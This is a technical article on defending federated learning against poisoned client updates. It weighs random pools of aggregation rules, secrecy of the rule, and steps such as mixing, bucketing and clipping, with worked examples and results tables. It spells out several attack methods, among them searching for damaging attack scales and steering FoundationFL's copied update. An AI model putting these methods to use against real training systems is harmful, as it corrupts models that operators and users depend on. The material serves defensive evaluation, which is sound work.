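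In the invented damage table for Krum and the median, secrecy reduces damage much less when the server picks its rule at random. If the server always uses Krum, an attacker who knows this does 8 damage, while one who has to guess between the small-scale and large-scale attacks averages (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5. If the server picks either rule with equal probability, an attacker who knows this does 4.5 and one who guesses averages 4.0. With the best draw, which uses Krum 5/12 of the time, both attacks do 3.9, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the pool.

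Secrecy therefore helps a server most when its defence is poor. It helps less as the probabilities of drawing each rule from the pool improve, and it doesn't help at all against an attack that hurts every rule in the pool equally. The pool may also be easy to guess, since the 2024 tests used a pool of four of the best-known rules.

Those tests, on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, compared servers that used a fixed rule known to the attacker, drew a rule at random from a pool known to the attacker, or drew one from a pool hidden from the attacker. One way of drawing from the hidden pool gave every rule the same probability. In the other, the server computed a trusted update from its own clean data, applied all four rules to the clients' updates, and gave each result a probability proportional to its similarity to the trusted update.

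The hidden pool with equal probabilities did better against tailored attacks than both the fixed rules and the known pool, and the weighted draw did better still. The ranking was the same with 200, 500 and 1,000 clients, and at three levels of heterogeneity on CIFAR-10.

The weighted draw's advantage comes from the clean data, so it isn't evidence that secrecy helps. A fair test would have given a server with a known pool the same data and weighting. Comparing the known and hidden pools is more informative, but the result depends on the attacker learning nothing during training.

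### Learning the rule from the shared model

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could identify a fixed hidden rule by trying different attacks and seeing which works best, so they recommend changing the rule at random. They didn't measure how many trials an attacker would need, or whether the attacker could identify a hidden pool of rules the same way.

An attacker could easily recognise some rules from the difference between two successive shared models, which shows what the server's rule returned. Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so an attacker whose update is chosen will see an exact copy of it. When the number of clients is odd, the median takes each parameter's value from a single client. With 41 clients and a million parameters, a typical client would find its own exact value in about 24,000 places. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum average several values, which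 produces no exact matches, and the noise that systems add for privacy would hide them under any rule.

Choosing the aggregation rule at random doesn't prevent this kind of recognition. If the server drew evenly from a hidden pool of four rules, and an attacker could identify the rule after each round, the attacker would know the whole pool after about eight rounds on average.

How often an attacker sees the global model depends on how many clients it controls. In the 2024 tests with 10% malicious clients, the server picked 40 of 200 clients per round, so at least one malicious client would receive the model in about 99% of rounds. In the 34,000-client FEMNIST test with 0.01% malicious clients, the attacker would see two models in a row about once in 40,000 rounds. If the server picked 5,000 clients per round, an attacker with the same share of clients would see two models in a row about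 15% of the time, although its own updates would be hard to trace among so many. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's earlier system also let each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. This limit slows down any attacker with few devices.

Two experiments show that attackers can learn useful information from the shared model. PoisonedFL, which uses past models to adjust the size of its updates, broke eight defences without identifying any of them, so keeping the rule secret gave no protection. In 2022, Li, Sun and Zheng used the server's model updates to estimate what the clients' data looked like, then built a simulated federation and trained an attack in it by trial and error. The resulting attacks were strong even against robust rules. Neither experiment measured how quickly an attacker can identify a rule or tested a server that draws its rule from a hidden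 pool, and nobody has shown how long such a pool would stay hidden.

Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a key is public. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply it by assuming the attacker knows the threshold for norm bounding. When a server chooses each round's aggregation rule at random from a pool, its random numbers work well as the key, because each round uses a new number and learning the last one doesn't help to predict the next. The list of rules is a poor key, since the server can't easily replace it once an attacker has worked it out.

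Delaying the attacker still helps. If training lasts 500 rounds and the attacker needs 400 to learn the pool of rules, secrecy protects most of the run. But an operator can't know how long the attacker will need, and the attacker may already know the pool from an earlier run, an employee or a published paper. It makes sense to choose the rules and their probabilities as if the attacker knew them, and to treat any secrecy as extra protection.

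The published program in Google's new system can load private settings when it runs, so a server could in principle disclose its pool of aggregation rules but keep secret the probability of drawing each one. Phones also take no part in training after the upload, so an attacker would not get the round-by-round feedback it would need to work out those probabilities.

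## What each added rule costs the attacker

An attacker who knows the pool of rules and the probability of drawing each one still has to work out what to send. In 2022, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argued that this becomes harder with each rule the server adds, making a successful attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to design.

They define Tᵢ, the cost of attacking rule i, as the number of elementary operations an attacker needs to make that rule's output point opposite to the honest one, to within a chosen angle. A smaller angle means a more effective attack and a higher cost. For a pool of M rules, they put the total cost at no less than the order of

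T₁ + T₂ + … + T_M.

Their argument takes one sentence. An attacker who spent less than this would fail to break at least one of the rules.

### Why the costs need not add up

An attack that fails against one rule may still succeed, because the attacker only has to make the average step harmful. Suppose that under some attack, three of four rules still make 1 unit of progress and the fourth makes −4. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25, so the model gets worse even though the attacker broke only one rule. The paper's resilience condition, which depends on the ratio M/q, allows for this.

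The argument also assumes that an attacker's work against one rule doesn't help against the next. In the earlier seven-client example, only Krum required the attacker to search for the malicious update value that would lower its result the most. That value, 0, also lowered the trimmed mean and the median as far as the attacker could.

Researchers running real attacks also reuse one attack against several rules. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023), which studies federated systems that learn to rank search results, attacks four robust rules with only three of Fang and colleagues' methods, because one method serves both the trimmed mean and the median. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker uses a formula derived for the plain average to choose which training labels to falsify. With no extra design work,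 the attack also did damage under the median and the trimmed mean, and it approached the harm done by *A Little Is Enough*.

Nobody has shown that tailoring an attack to each rule takes much work. Attacking the trimmed mean requires no search. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2024) describes a similar shortcut for M-estimators, a family of rules that give distant values less weight. For the versions that treat each parameter separately, the attacker takes the median of the honest values and adds a fixed multiple of their typical distance from it. The attacker then repeats the calculation once with its own values included.

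Even if the sum were a true minimum, it would grow only in proportion to the number of rules. Adding ten rules to a pool of ten would double the attacker's work, whereas adding ten bits to an encryption key multiplies the number of possible keys by about 1,000. The sum also counts nearly identical rules separately. For the pool of 64 rules in the 2022 experiments, it includes 16 attacks on versions of Krum, although one attack may defeat them all.

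### A joint attack with one unknown

In an appendix, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues write down the problem that an attacker would have to solve to defeat the whole pool at once. Let ḡ be the average of the honest updates. The attacker chooses its f updates to minimise

the largest value, over all rules m, of (output of rule m) · ḡ.

If the minimum is negative, every rule moves the model backwards, and the attack succeeds whichever rule the server draws. The paper also requires the malicious updates to stay a set distance apart, in case the server rejects near-copies.

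With two malicious clients and a million parameters, this problem has two million unknowns. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues call it NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They attribute this to its "complex and nonconvex constraints" but don't give a proof, and some nonconvex problems are easy to solve. NP-hardness would only rule out a fast method that always finds the exact optimum. Fang and colleagues attacked Krum, whose output is also nonconvex, by halving one number until the attack worked.

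The joint problem is also harder than the one the attacker faces. For an even draw, the attacker only needs

(1/M) × the sum over all rules of (output of rule m) · ḡ

to be negative. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so any solution to the joint problem also satisfies this condition. The reverse isn't true, as the pool with one broken rule out of four illustrates.

The paper then simplifies the joint problem by dropping the similarity filter and having all the malicious clients send the same reversed average, −εḡ, where the attack scale ε is the only unknown. The problem is still nonconvex, and the paper leaves efficient methods for solving it to future work. But for any given ε, the attacker can run each rule once on the resulting updates and calculate either the largest value or the average across the rules. It can then try a range of scales and keep the best one.

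An attacker could cover the range used in the 2022 experiments by trying twenty scales from 0.1 to 10, each about 27% larger than the last, and would need only one that works. Krum's output jumps as the scale changes, so the search could miss a narrow range in which the attack works, but a finer grid would reduce that risk. A failed search wouldn't prove that the pool is safe, because a different kind of update might succeed.

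### Seconds per round

The paper's timings give a rough estimate of the attacker's computing time. With 12 clients, a small image classifier and a T4 graphics card, a round of MixTailor averaged 4.98 milliseconds over ten rounds. At that speed, testing 20 scales against each of 64 rules would take 1,280 trial aggregations, or about 6.4 seconds. One more rule would add 20 trials, or about 0.1 seconds.

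| Rules in the pool | Search time per round | Search time over 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 64 | 6.4 seconds | 89 hours |
| 65 | 6.5 seconds | 90 hours |
| 128 | 12.7 seconds | 177 hours |

The first row is relevant to the 64-rule pool if the 16 versions in each family behave alike, because the attacker could then test only one version from each family. The last column uses the length of the paper's runs on handwritten digits.

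If a graphics card costs $1 an hour to rent, searching against 64 rules for the whole run would cost about $89, and a 65th rule would add about $1.40. By comparison, Mozaffari and colleagues priced 112 fake clients at $112 and 100 hijacked clients with real data at $10,000. Getting control of enough clients is therefore likely to cost an attacker more than searching against extra rules.

A larger model would take longer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times as large would need more than ten minutes per round on the same card. But the trials are independent, so an attacker could divide them among several machines. If the best scale changes slowly, the attacker could also reuse one that worked in an earlier round.

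An attacker could fit a search of a few seconds into a federated round among phones, as long as it had the honest updates or a good estimate of them. Such a round usually takes minutes, because the server waits for the phones to train and upload their results. Machines in a data centre can finish a training step in milliseconds, so a client that paused for six seconds would miss the step. The attacker would have to choose its scale in advance there, and a larger pool would be a more serious obstacle.

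The search also depends on what the attacker can see. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* tested this with Krum on search-ranking data. When 10 or 20% of clients were malicious, the attack was stronger if the attacker saw all the honest updates than if it estimated them from its own clients. The advantage shrank at 30 and 40%, when the attacker had more clients to learn from.

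### Whether there is an attack to find

The amount of computation a search takes doesn't show whether a successful attack exists. In the seven-client example, two malicious clients can't push the result of Krum, the trimmed mean or the median below zero, whatever they send. The attacker can slow training in that round but can't reverse it, even with unlimited computing power. In another earlier example, with 1,000 honest and 250 malicious clients, Min-Max reversed the results of all three rules without running any of them.

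A pool is therefore secure against accuracy attacks if no update can make its average step harmful. If a update that does so is easy to find, an attacker with enough computing time and information can probably defeat the pool. Adding a rule helps most when it removes successful attacks. If it only makes the attacker run more trials, it delays the attack by a fraction of a second per round.

Theory gives a reason to expect that different rules can remove different attacks. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) describes a server with 11 clients, four of them malicious. In a "sneak attack", the variance of the honest updates limits the harm the malicious clients can do. In a "siege attack", they send outliers, and the possible harm has no such limit. The server could receive the same 11 updates in both cases, so it can't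 tell which attack it faces without knowing how much honest updates vary.

So no fixed rule is best against both attacks. In the paper's example, a server that runs two rules, one suited to each attack, gets at least one result close to the honest average. A server that picks one of the two at random would still use the wrong rule about half the time. Whether its average step was harmful would depend on how large that rule's error was.

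Schroth and colleagues are more pessimistic about random pools, concluding that MixTailor is "only as good as its worst aggregator". They measure a rule's sensitivity by the change in its output when malicious updates join the honest ones, multiplied by the total number of updates. MixTailor's sensitivity to a given attack is the average sensitivity of the rules in its pool.

That claim is true if one rule has unlimited sensitivity, as the plain average does, but too strong if every rule's sensitivity has a ceiling. In the invented damage table, Krum's worst loss was 8 and the median's was 6, but an even draw between them lost at most 4.5 on average because the two worst cases came from different attacks. The average damage across the rules is still the right quantity for an attacker to maximise, and it leaves one function to search instead of 64.

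### The test with an adaptive attacker

In a 2022 experiment on the MNIST digits, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues tested the pool of rules against an attacker that chose a new scale in every round. Against Krum or the median alone, the attacker ran the rule with scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, then sent the update that gave the smallest dot product between the rule's output and the true gradient.

Accuracy was 83–85% with Krum, 85–87% with the median and 91.8–92.6% with the mix, compared with 97.6–97.7% for the ideal server, which averaged only honest updates. The mix was therefore 5 to 6 points below the ideal, about half the median's gap. This is the paper's best evidence that a random pool can withstand an attacker that adjusts to it.

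But the attacker facing the mix used a much weaker method than the attackers facing the fixed rules. In each round, it picked one rule at random from the pool and used the most damaging of the four scales against that rule. The server then drew its own rule separately. The two rules matched in about one round in 64 and came from the same family in about one in four. The attacker never calculated which scale did the most damage on average across the pool.

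The researchers limited the attacker to one rule per round so that attacking the mix would take about as much computing as attacking Krum or the median. That is a reasonable way to compare defences, but a real attacker wouldn't have to accept the limit. Testing all four scales against all 64 rules would have taken about 1.3 seconds per round, or nearly 18 hours over 50,000 rounds. Someone attacking one system could manage that, though it would have been inconvenient for researchers running many experiments.

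Attackers who don't know the aggregation rule commonly guess one. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 benchmark that when an attack requires knowing the rule, such an attacker may assume one at random. If the attacker knows the pool of possible rules, guessing one ignores information about the others.

The researchers also tested *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that doesn't use a reversed average. All the rules and the mix withstood it. But with 12 clients, two of them malicious, the attack's standard formula gives a shift of zero, so the malicious clients would send the honest average. If the researchers used that formula, the test didn't measure robustness.

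A stronger test would search in each round for the updates that do the most damage to the pool, weighting each rule by its probability of being drawn. It would try several harmful directions and many scales, and keep the chosen direction steady so that the damage accumulated. It should also use harder tasks than recognising digits. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers on defences in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* and argued that researchers had largely overlooked how the choice of experimental setup affects results.

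The parts of such a test already exist for single defences:

- *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) sets the attack scale to the value that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average.
- The attacker in *EnCAgg* (2026) simulates a defence that compresses, clusters and filters updates, then adjusts its own updates to pass.
- Schroth and colleagues search for the most damaging update whose effect points in nearly the same direction as in the previous round. On handwritten digits, their attack reduced a rule based on one M-estimator to random guessing.

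A researcher could attack a random pool by replacing the single rule's output in any of these searches with the pool's average output. No published experiment appears to have done this. Zhao and colleagues came closest in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024), where the attacker chose from a short list of ready-made attacks based on their average damage to a known pool. The mix's lead of about six points over the median has so far been measured only against a weak attacker, and a stronger one could reduce or reverse it.

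### What happened with adversarial examples

In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues tested a similar idea against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. They combined weak defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, but attackers who took the whole combination into account could still fool it with small changes to the input.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven worked mainly by making it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to change the input. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence made random choices, they averaged over many possible choices and attacked the average. Nobody appears to have tried this against a pool of aggregation rules.

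Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues later proved in *Randomization Matters* (2020) that, under certain conditions, a random mixture of classifiers can do better than any single fixed one. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the usual adaptive tests could make random mixtures look safer than they were. They designed an attack that defeated mixtures which had passed those tests.

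A pool of rules could be more useful in federated learning than in image classification. Someone attacking a classifier needs only one altered input to work and can often try again, while an attacker in federated learning usually has to do harm over many rounds. Aggregation rules can also have proven limits on their error when malicious clients are a minority. The earlier failures are therefore mainly a reason to distrust a defence until someone has attacked it as a whole.

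### What the defender pays

Adding a rule can also increase the server's computing time. In the 2022 timings, a plain average took 0.06 milliseconds and MixTailor's mix took 4.98, though both are negligible when a round lasts minutes. MixTailor runs only one rule per round, so a new rule increases the average time only if it is slower than the existing average. A server that ran all 64 rules and chose among the results would need about 0.32 seconds.

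The difference becomes much larger when the server has to keep individual updates private. Zhang and colleagues report that a private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds of server time, or about four hours, for a single round with 32 clients and a standard image-recognition network. Calculating distances between encrypted updates took most of that time. Earlier private systems avoided the median and the trimmed mean because these rules need many private comparisons, which are even more demanding than distance calculations.

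Compressing the updates first reduces this computing time, but only for rules that compare whole updates, not for those that sort each parameter's values. A varied pool would probably need both kinds of rule. An attacker simulating the pool can run every rule on unencrypted copies of its own clients' updates. In such a system, an added rule could require far more computing time from the server than from the attacker.

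Extra rules also need tuning. Many have their own settings, such as the share of values to trim, the distance at which to clip or the number of malicious clients to expect. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say that an operator can add a rule to MixTailor without introducing new settings, but this is true only of the random draw of a rule. All the rules in a pool also share one learning rate. In the 2022 experiments, training with the median sometimes failed at a rate of 0.1 even without an attacker, so adding the median to a pool could force the operator to choose a lower rate for every rule.

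Finally, an added rule can lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. In 2024, Schroth and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 30 honest clients that exchanged models directly with their neighbours. Accuracy was about 98% with the plain average, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, and about 96% with the median and the geometric median. On a simpler regression task, training took much longer with two of the M-estimators than with the other rules. Adding a slow rule to a pool may therefore lengthen training, which would also give an attacker more rounds in which to do harm.

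An added rule that lowers accuracy does so in every training run, but it protects the model only in runs that someone attacks. Suppose a rule lowers accuracy by 1 point in runs without an attack and raises it by a net 6 points in runs with one. The rule is worth adding only if the chance of an attack on a given run is above one in seven.

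## Whether a defence that helps one rule helps the others

An operator can also keep its aggregation rule and change the updates that go into it. Clients can smooth their updates before sending them, and the server can average, clip or pad the updates it receives. The designers of these steps present them as improvements for many rules. If they are right, one shared step might protect Krum, the median and the trimmed mean better than combining the three rules in a pool.

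The usual argument that a defence helps every rule is based on the robustness coefficient, which limits a rule's error in proportion to the variance of the honest updates. A step that halves the variance therefore halves the limit for every rule. However, most of these steps also process the malicious updates, and can make them look more like honest ones.

### Momentum on the clients

With client momentum, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

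mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ.

Over time, momentum multiplies the variance from random noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With the common setting β = 0.9, that is about one nineteenth, which leaves much less noise to mask a malicious update. However, momentum doesn't remove heterogeneity.

Allouah and colleagues used momentum with β = 0.9 in their 2023 tests on handwritten digits, and the bare rules still did badly when clients held very different data. They didn't run the same comparison without momentum, so their results don't show how much it helped each rule.

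Momentum also needs tuning. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, point out that its theoretically correct settings depend on the noise, the share of malicious clients and the strength of the aggregation rule. They propose a version that averages both gradients and past models and uses a learning rate that depends only on how quickly gradients change. In their tests, it held up better than ordinary momentum when nearly half the clients were malicious, but often learned more slowly under weaker attacks.

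### Averaging updates before the rule

Bucketing, a pre-aggregation step that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, averages the updates in small random groups. The usual group size is n/(2f), rounded down. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, this gives nine groups, and the malicious clients could end up in four different groups. The share of inputs they can influence would then rise from 24% to 44%. Bucketing reduces the variance of honest inputs only on average, because some random groupings put similar clients together and don't reduce it.

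Bucketing can also make the trimmed mean identical to the median, in which case a pool containing both has the same rule twice. For example, with nine group averages, up to four of which may be malicious, the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest values and keeps the middle one, which is the median.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no random element. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, counting itself. The n − f updates in this average can differ from the n − f honest ones in at most f places, so the result can't be too far from the honest mean. From this, Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule has coefficient κ, the rule with mixing has a coefficient of at most

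(8f / (n − f)) × (κ + 1).

The proof uses only the rule's κ and nothing about how the rule works, which is why the result applies to so many rules.

In the seven-client example, the honest clients send 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9, and both malicious clients send 0. Mixing averages the five nearest values in each case. The client at 0.8, for instance, gets the average of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.2 and one of the malicious zeros, which is 0.62. The server ends up with

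0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.62, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0.

Krum now returns 0.4 instead of 0.2, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0. But the same step moves the median further away, from 0.8 to 0.62, and leaves the trimmed mean almost unchanged at 0.67.

Although mixing makes the median somewhat less accurate in the actual case, it improves the worst-case guarantee, which must also cover the case where the clients at 1.1 and 1.9 are malicious. The honest average is then 0.4, and the median is closer to it with mixing than without. Over all 21 possible pairs of malicious clients, mixing lowers the median's highest ratio of squared error to honest variance from 0.91 to 0.48, and Krum's from 2.13 to 1.2.

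The general formula doesn't guarantee even this much. For seven clients, two of them malicious, it gives 3.2(κ + 1), which is higher than κ for every rule. It can guarantee an improvement only when fewer than one client in nine is malicious. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, mixing lowers Krum's proven coefficient from 6.3 to 3.1. With ten malicious clients, the proven coefficient is slightly higher with mixing than without it.

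### Gains by rule and by attack

In practice, mixing helped well outside that range. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in Allouah and colleagues' 2023 tests on MNIST, where four of the 17 clients were malicious and data differed greatly between clients.

| Rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner product manipulation | False labels | Reversed updates | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
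| Krum | +68.1 | +59.8 | +80.3 | +31.3 | +10.9 |
| Median | +11.8 | +55.7 | +60.1 | +57.1 | +33.4 |
| Trimmed mean | +2.9 | +10.0 | +57.9 | +57.3 | +6.2 |
| Geometric median | −10.8 | +9.7 | +0.3 | +28.5 | +0.3 |

Most of the large gains were in rules that had been failing. The geometric median was already the strongest of the four and lost accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*, although results under that attack varied by several points between runs.

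Bucketing was less consistent. It raised the geometric median's accuracy by 33 points under reversed updates but lowered it by 52 points under *A Little Is Enough*, from 92.0% to 39.8%. Under the latter attack, it raised Krum's accuracy by 35 points, so an operator who had tested bucketing only with Krum would have wrongly expected it to help the geometric median too.

### Clipping

Researchers had often shortened long updates before aggregation without explaining why it helped. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, found that a fixed limit on update length helps against some attacks but does harm under others.

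If every honest client sends 10 and the limit is 2, the server can't return more than 2. The error is then at least 8 even though the honest updates have zero variance, so the combination has no finite κ. During training, an attack that damages the model can make honest gradients longer, and a fixed limit then shortens the updates that would repair the model. On MNIST with extremely different data across clients, a limit of 2 worked well against reversed updates, but training collapsed when malicious clients used false labels.

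Adaptive clipping sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server ranks them by length and shortens the longest k to the length of the next one, where

k = 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down.

When some clients are malicious, at least f + 1 updates are at least as long as the clipping limit, so at least one of these is honest. After clipping, the malicious updates therefore can't be longer than the longest honest one, whichever aggregation rule follows. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with two malicious clients out of nine and moderately different data across clients. All runs also used mixing and momentum.

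| Attack | No clipping | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 5 | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product manipulation | 43.0 | 52.6 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 47.2 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Reversed updates | 66.4 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| False labels | 85.9 | 58.4 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Mimic | 85.7 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 85.4 |

Even the adaptive limit lost 4.4 points under false labels. The median showed the same pattern, gaining 41 points under inner product manipulation and losing 5 under false labels. An operator who expects only false labels would do better without clipping, but few operators can know in advance that they will face no other attack.

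The theory does not fully explain these results. Adaptive clipping can as much as triple a rule's proven coefficient, which weakens the general guarantee even though accuracy improves. Allouah and colleagues also proved a better guarantee for models that start training with small gradients, but it applies only when the malicious share is close to the most that any method could tolerate. With 640 clients or fewer, it covers at most one value of f. Their experiments support the idea that the starting point matters. When they multiplied good starting parameters by five, clipping no longer helped, though training without an attacker did equally badly.

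### Changing the result, or adding updates

Dahan and Levy's centred trimmed meta-aggregator runs after the rule instead of before it. The server first applies any robust rule, then averages the n − f updates nearest to the rule's output. The defence should carry over to other rules because it only needs the rule to supply a reasonable centre. The proven bound on its coefficient is 16(f/n)(1 + κ), which can be lower than the rule's own κ only if fewer than one client in 16 is malicious.

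In the seven-client example, this method moves Krum's result from 0.2 to 0.4 and the median's from 0.8 to 0.62, just as mixing does. It is faster than mixing because it compares each update with a single point instead of comparing every pair of updates, so it takes little more computation than a plain average.

In Dahan and Levy's 2024 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their defence often matched bucketing and mixing, and sometimes did better. They say it may struggle against strong versions of *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, which stay within the normal noise. They gave all clients similar data, so the tests don't show how well the defence works when clients' data differ.

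FoundationFL, the method in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), adds updates instead of altering them. The server forms two extreme vectors from the largest and smallest values that clients sent for each parameter. It finds the client whose update is farthest from its nearer extreme vector, adds n/2 copies of that update to the clients' updates, and applies the trimmed mean or the median. The copies make the set less varied, which should reduce the influence of outliers.

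With seven clients and malicious updates at 0, the server would copy the client at 1.0. With three copies, the median rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the trimmed mean from 0.67 to 0.83.

The trimmed mean's error depends heavily on which updates the server adds. Under an attack tailored to the trimmed mean, its error on MNIST was 5% with FoundationFL's copied updates, but rose to 91% when the server instead added random updates with the same average and spread as the clients' updates. FoundationFL also helped FLAME, whose error under the same attack fell from 17% to 10%. However, FoundationFL's convergence proof assumes that the server makes the extra updates from its own clean data, whereas the method copies an update from a client that could be malicious.

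The next table shows by how many percentage points each step changed each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks tested. The clipping rows show the effect of adding adaptive clipping to rules that already had mixing.

| Step | Attacks | Malicious clients | Data | Krum or MultiKrum | Geometric median | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | 5 | 4 of 17 | MNIST, very different | +25.9 | −18.0 | +23.3 | +15.4 |
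| Mixing | 5 | 4 of 17 | MNIST, very different | +59.9 | +17.4 | +55.7 | +51.6 |
| Adaptive clipping | 5 | 1 of 17 | CIFAR-10, different | +17.8 | +25.8 | +26.0 | +16.2 |
| Adaptive clipping | 5 | 1 of 17 | CIFAR-10, very different | +19.4 | +44.0 | +49.0 | +19.8 |
| FoundationFL | 6 | 20 of 100 | MNIST, moderately different | – | – | +16 | +22 |

Mixing and adaptive clipping raised the worst result of every rule tested, but bucketing did not do so for every rule. The steps cannot be ranked from these rows, because the tasks and attackers differ.

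### Whether the attacks faced the whole defence

A defensive step can appear to help many rules because the attacks were designed for a server that didn't use it. In the tests of mixing and adaptive clipping, two of the five attacks, *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, adapted to the whole defence. In every round, the attacker tried a range of strengths and kept the one that moved the server's final output farthest from the honest average, but the direction of the push stayed fixed. The other three attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

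With mixing, each of the four rules had its lowest accuracy, between 70 and 79%, under one of the two tuned attacks. Without those attacks, the lowest accuracies would have been 82 to 86%. The attacker searched over only one number and looked only one round ahead, so a more thorough search could well have done more damage.

In the seven-client example, the malicious value of 0 was the best choice against bare Krum, but with mixing it lowers Krum's result only to 0.4. Such a search can find a stronger attack. If both malicious clients send −0.29, mixing spreads that value to their neighbours, and Krum returns 0.28. Bare Krum would have ignored −0.29 and returned 0.8. The median also falls further, to 0.56. Mixing still improves Krum's worst result in this example, but by less than half as much as it appears to under the old attack.

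FoundationFL's main comparison included two attacks tailored to rules without the server's added copies of client updates, one for Krum and one for the trimmed mean and median. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the rule and sees every client's update but can't see the copies. This secrecy seems weak, because an attacker who knows the formula can work out which update the server will copy.

Suppose both malicious clients in the example send −1.5. This stretches the range of values so that the honest client at 0.2 is now farthest from both extremes. The server copies 0.2 three times, which lowers the median from 0.8 to 0.2 and the trimmed mean from 0.67 to 0.43. In a real model, the server picks one client using all the parameters together, so steering its choice may be much harder. Testing this would require an attack designed to steer that choice.

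A defence that helps several rules can also fail under new conditions. Mixing kept all four rules at 70% or above in the 2023 tests. In the 2025 tests, where each honest client held only one or two kinds of digit, a single malicious client out of 11 reduced the trimmed mean and the geometric median to about 15% despite mixing. Adaptive clipping brought both back above 85%, but its results also declined with three or more malicious clients.

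### What a fair test across rules needs

ByzFL, a software library by González and colleagues (2025), makes such comparisons much easier to run. Its ten robust rules include MultiKrum, both medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. A researcher can apply bucketing, mixing, fixed clipping or adaptive clipping before any of them, control how much the clients' data differ, and define the whole experiment in one settings file. The library also has versions of *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation that search for the attack strength most harmful to the chosen rule.

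Its main score is a defence's worst result across attacks, where each result is the highest accuracy the model reaches during training. This is generous, because a model that learns well and then collapses is still scored at its peak. To use the model from that peak, an operator would need test data to identify it and would have to save the model in time. A fair comparison should also report final accuracy.

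A test of an added defence step should run every rule with and without the step, under the same momentum, data and learning rate, and include runs with no attacker. The attacks need to target the complete defence and be able to vary in direction as well as strength. Results for each rule and attack matter as much as the worst case, because an average would have hidden the 52 points that the geometric median lost with bucketing. Some runs should give the server a wrong estimate of f, since mixing and adaptive clipping both rely on that estimate.

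ByzFL's rules and attacks also work on plain lists of vectors, outside its training system. A researcher could therefore implement random selection from a pool of rules as another rule and compare it directly with a single rule that uses mixing.

### One shared step compared with more rules

The 2023 MNIST results allow a rough comparison between mixing and choosing among bare rules. If a server always chose the best of the four bare rules for the current attack, its lowest accuracy would be 57.9%, which the geometric median scored under reversed updates. The trimmed mean with mixing never fell below 79.0%. The shared mixing step therefore gave a lowest accuracy 21 points higher than perfect selection would, and a real selector or a random draw would probably do worse than perfect selection.

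| Defence | Lowest accuracy across five attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single bare rule | 57.9 |
| Perfect choice among four bare rules | 57.9 |
| Best single rule with mixing | 79.0 |
| Perfect choice among four rules with mixing | 79.9 |

Once the server used mixing, choosing perfectly among the four rules added less than a point, well within the variation between runs. One reason may be that mixing makes the rules behave more alike. In the seven-client example, the three rules' results span a range of 0.6 without mixing and 0.27 with it. Adaptive clipping had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 when clients held very different data. The four rules' lowest accuracies ranged from 13.7 to 40.7% before clipping and from 59.9 to 62.7% after it. After either step, a server choosing from a pool of rules therefore has smaller differences to exploit.

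Like the earlier calculations for mixed rules, this comparison ignores any effect of switching rules during training. All four rules assess each update only by comparing it with the others, so the result is little evidence of what adding a rule that uses clean data would do. None of the attacks tested targeted a pool of rules, with or without mixing.
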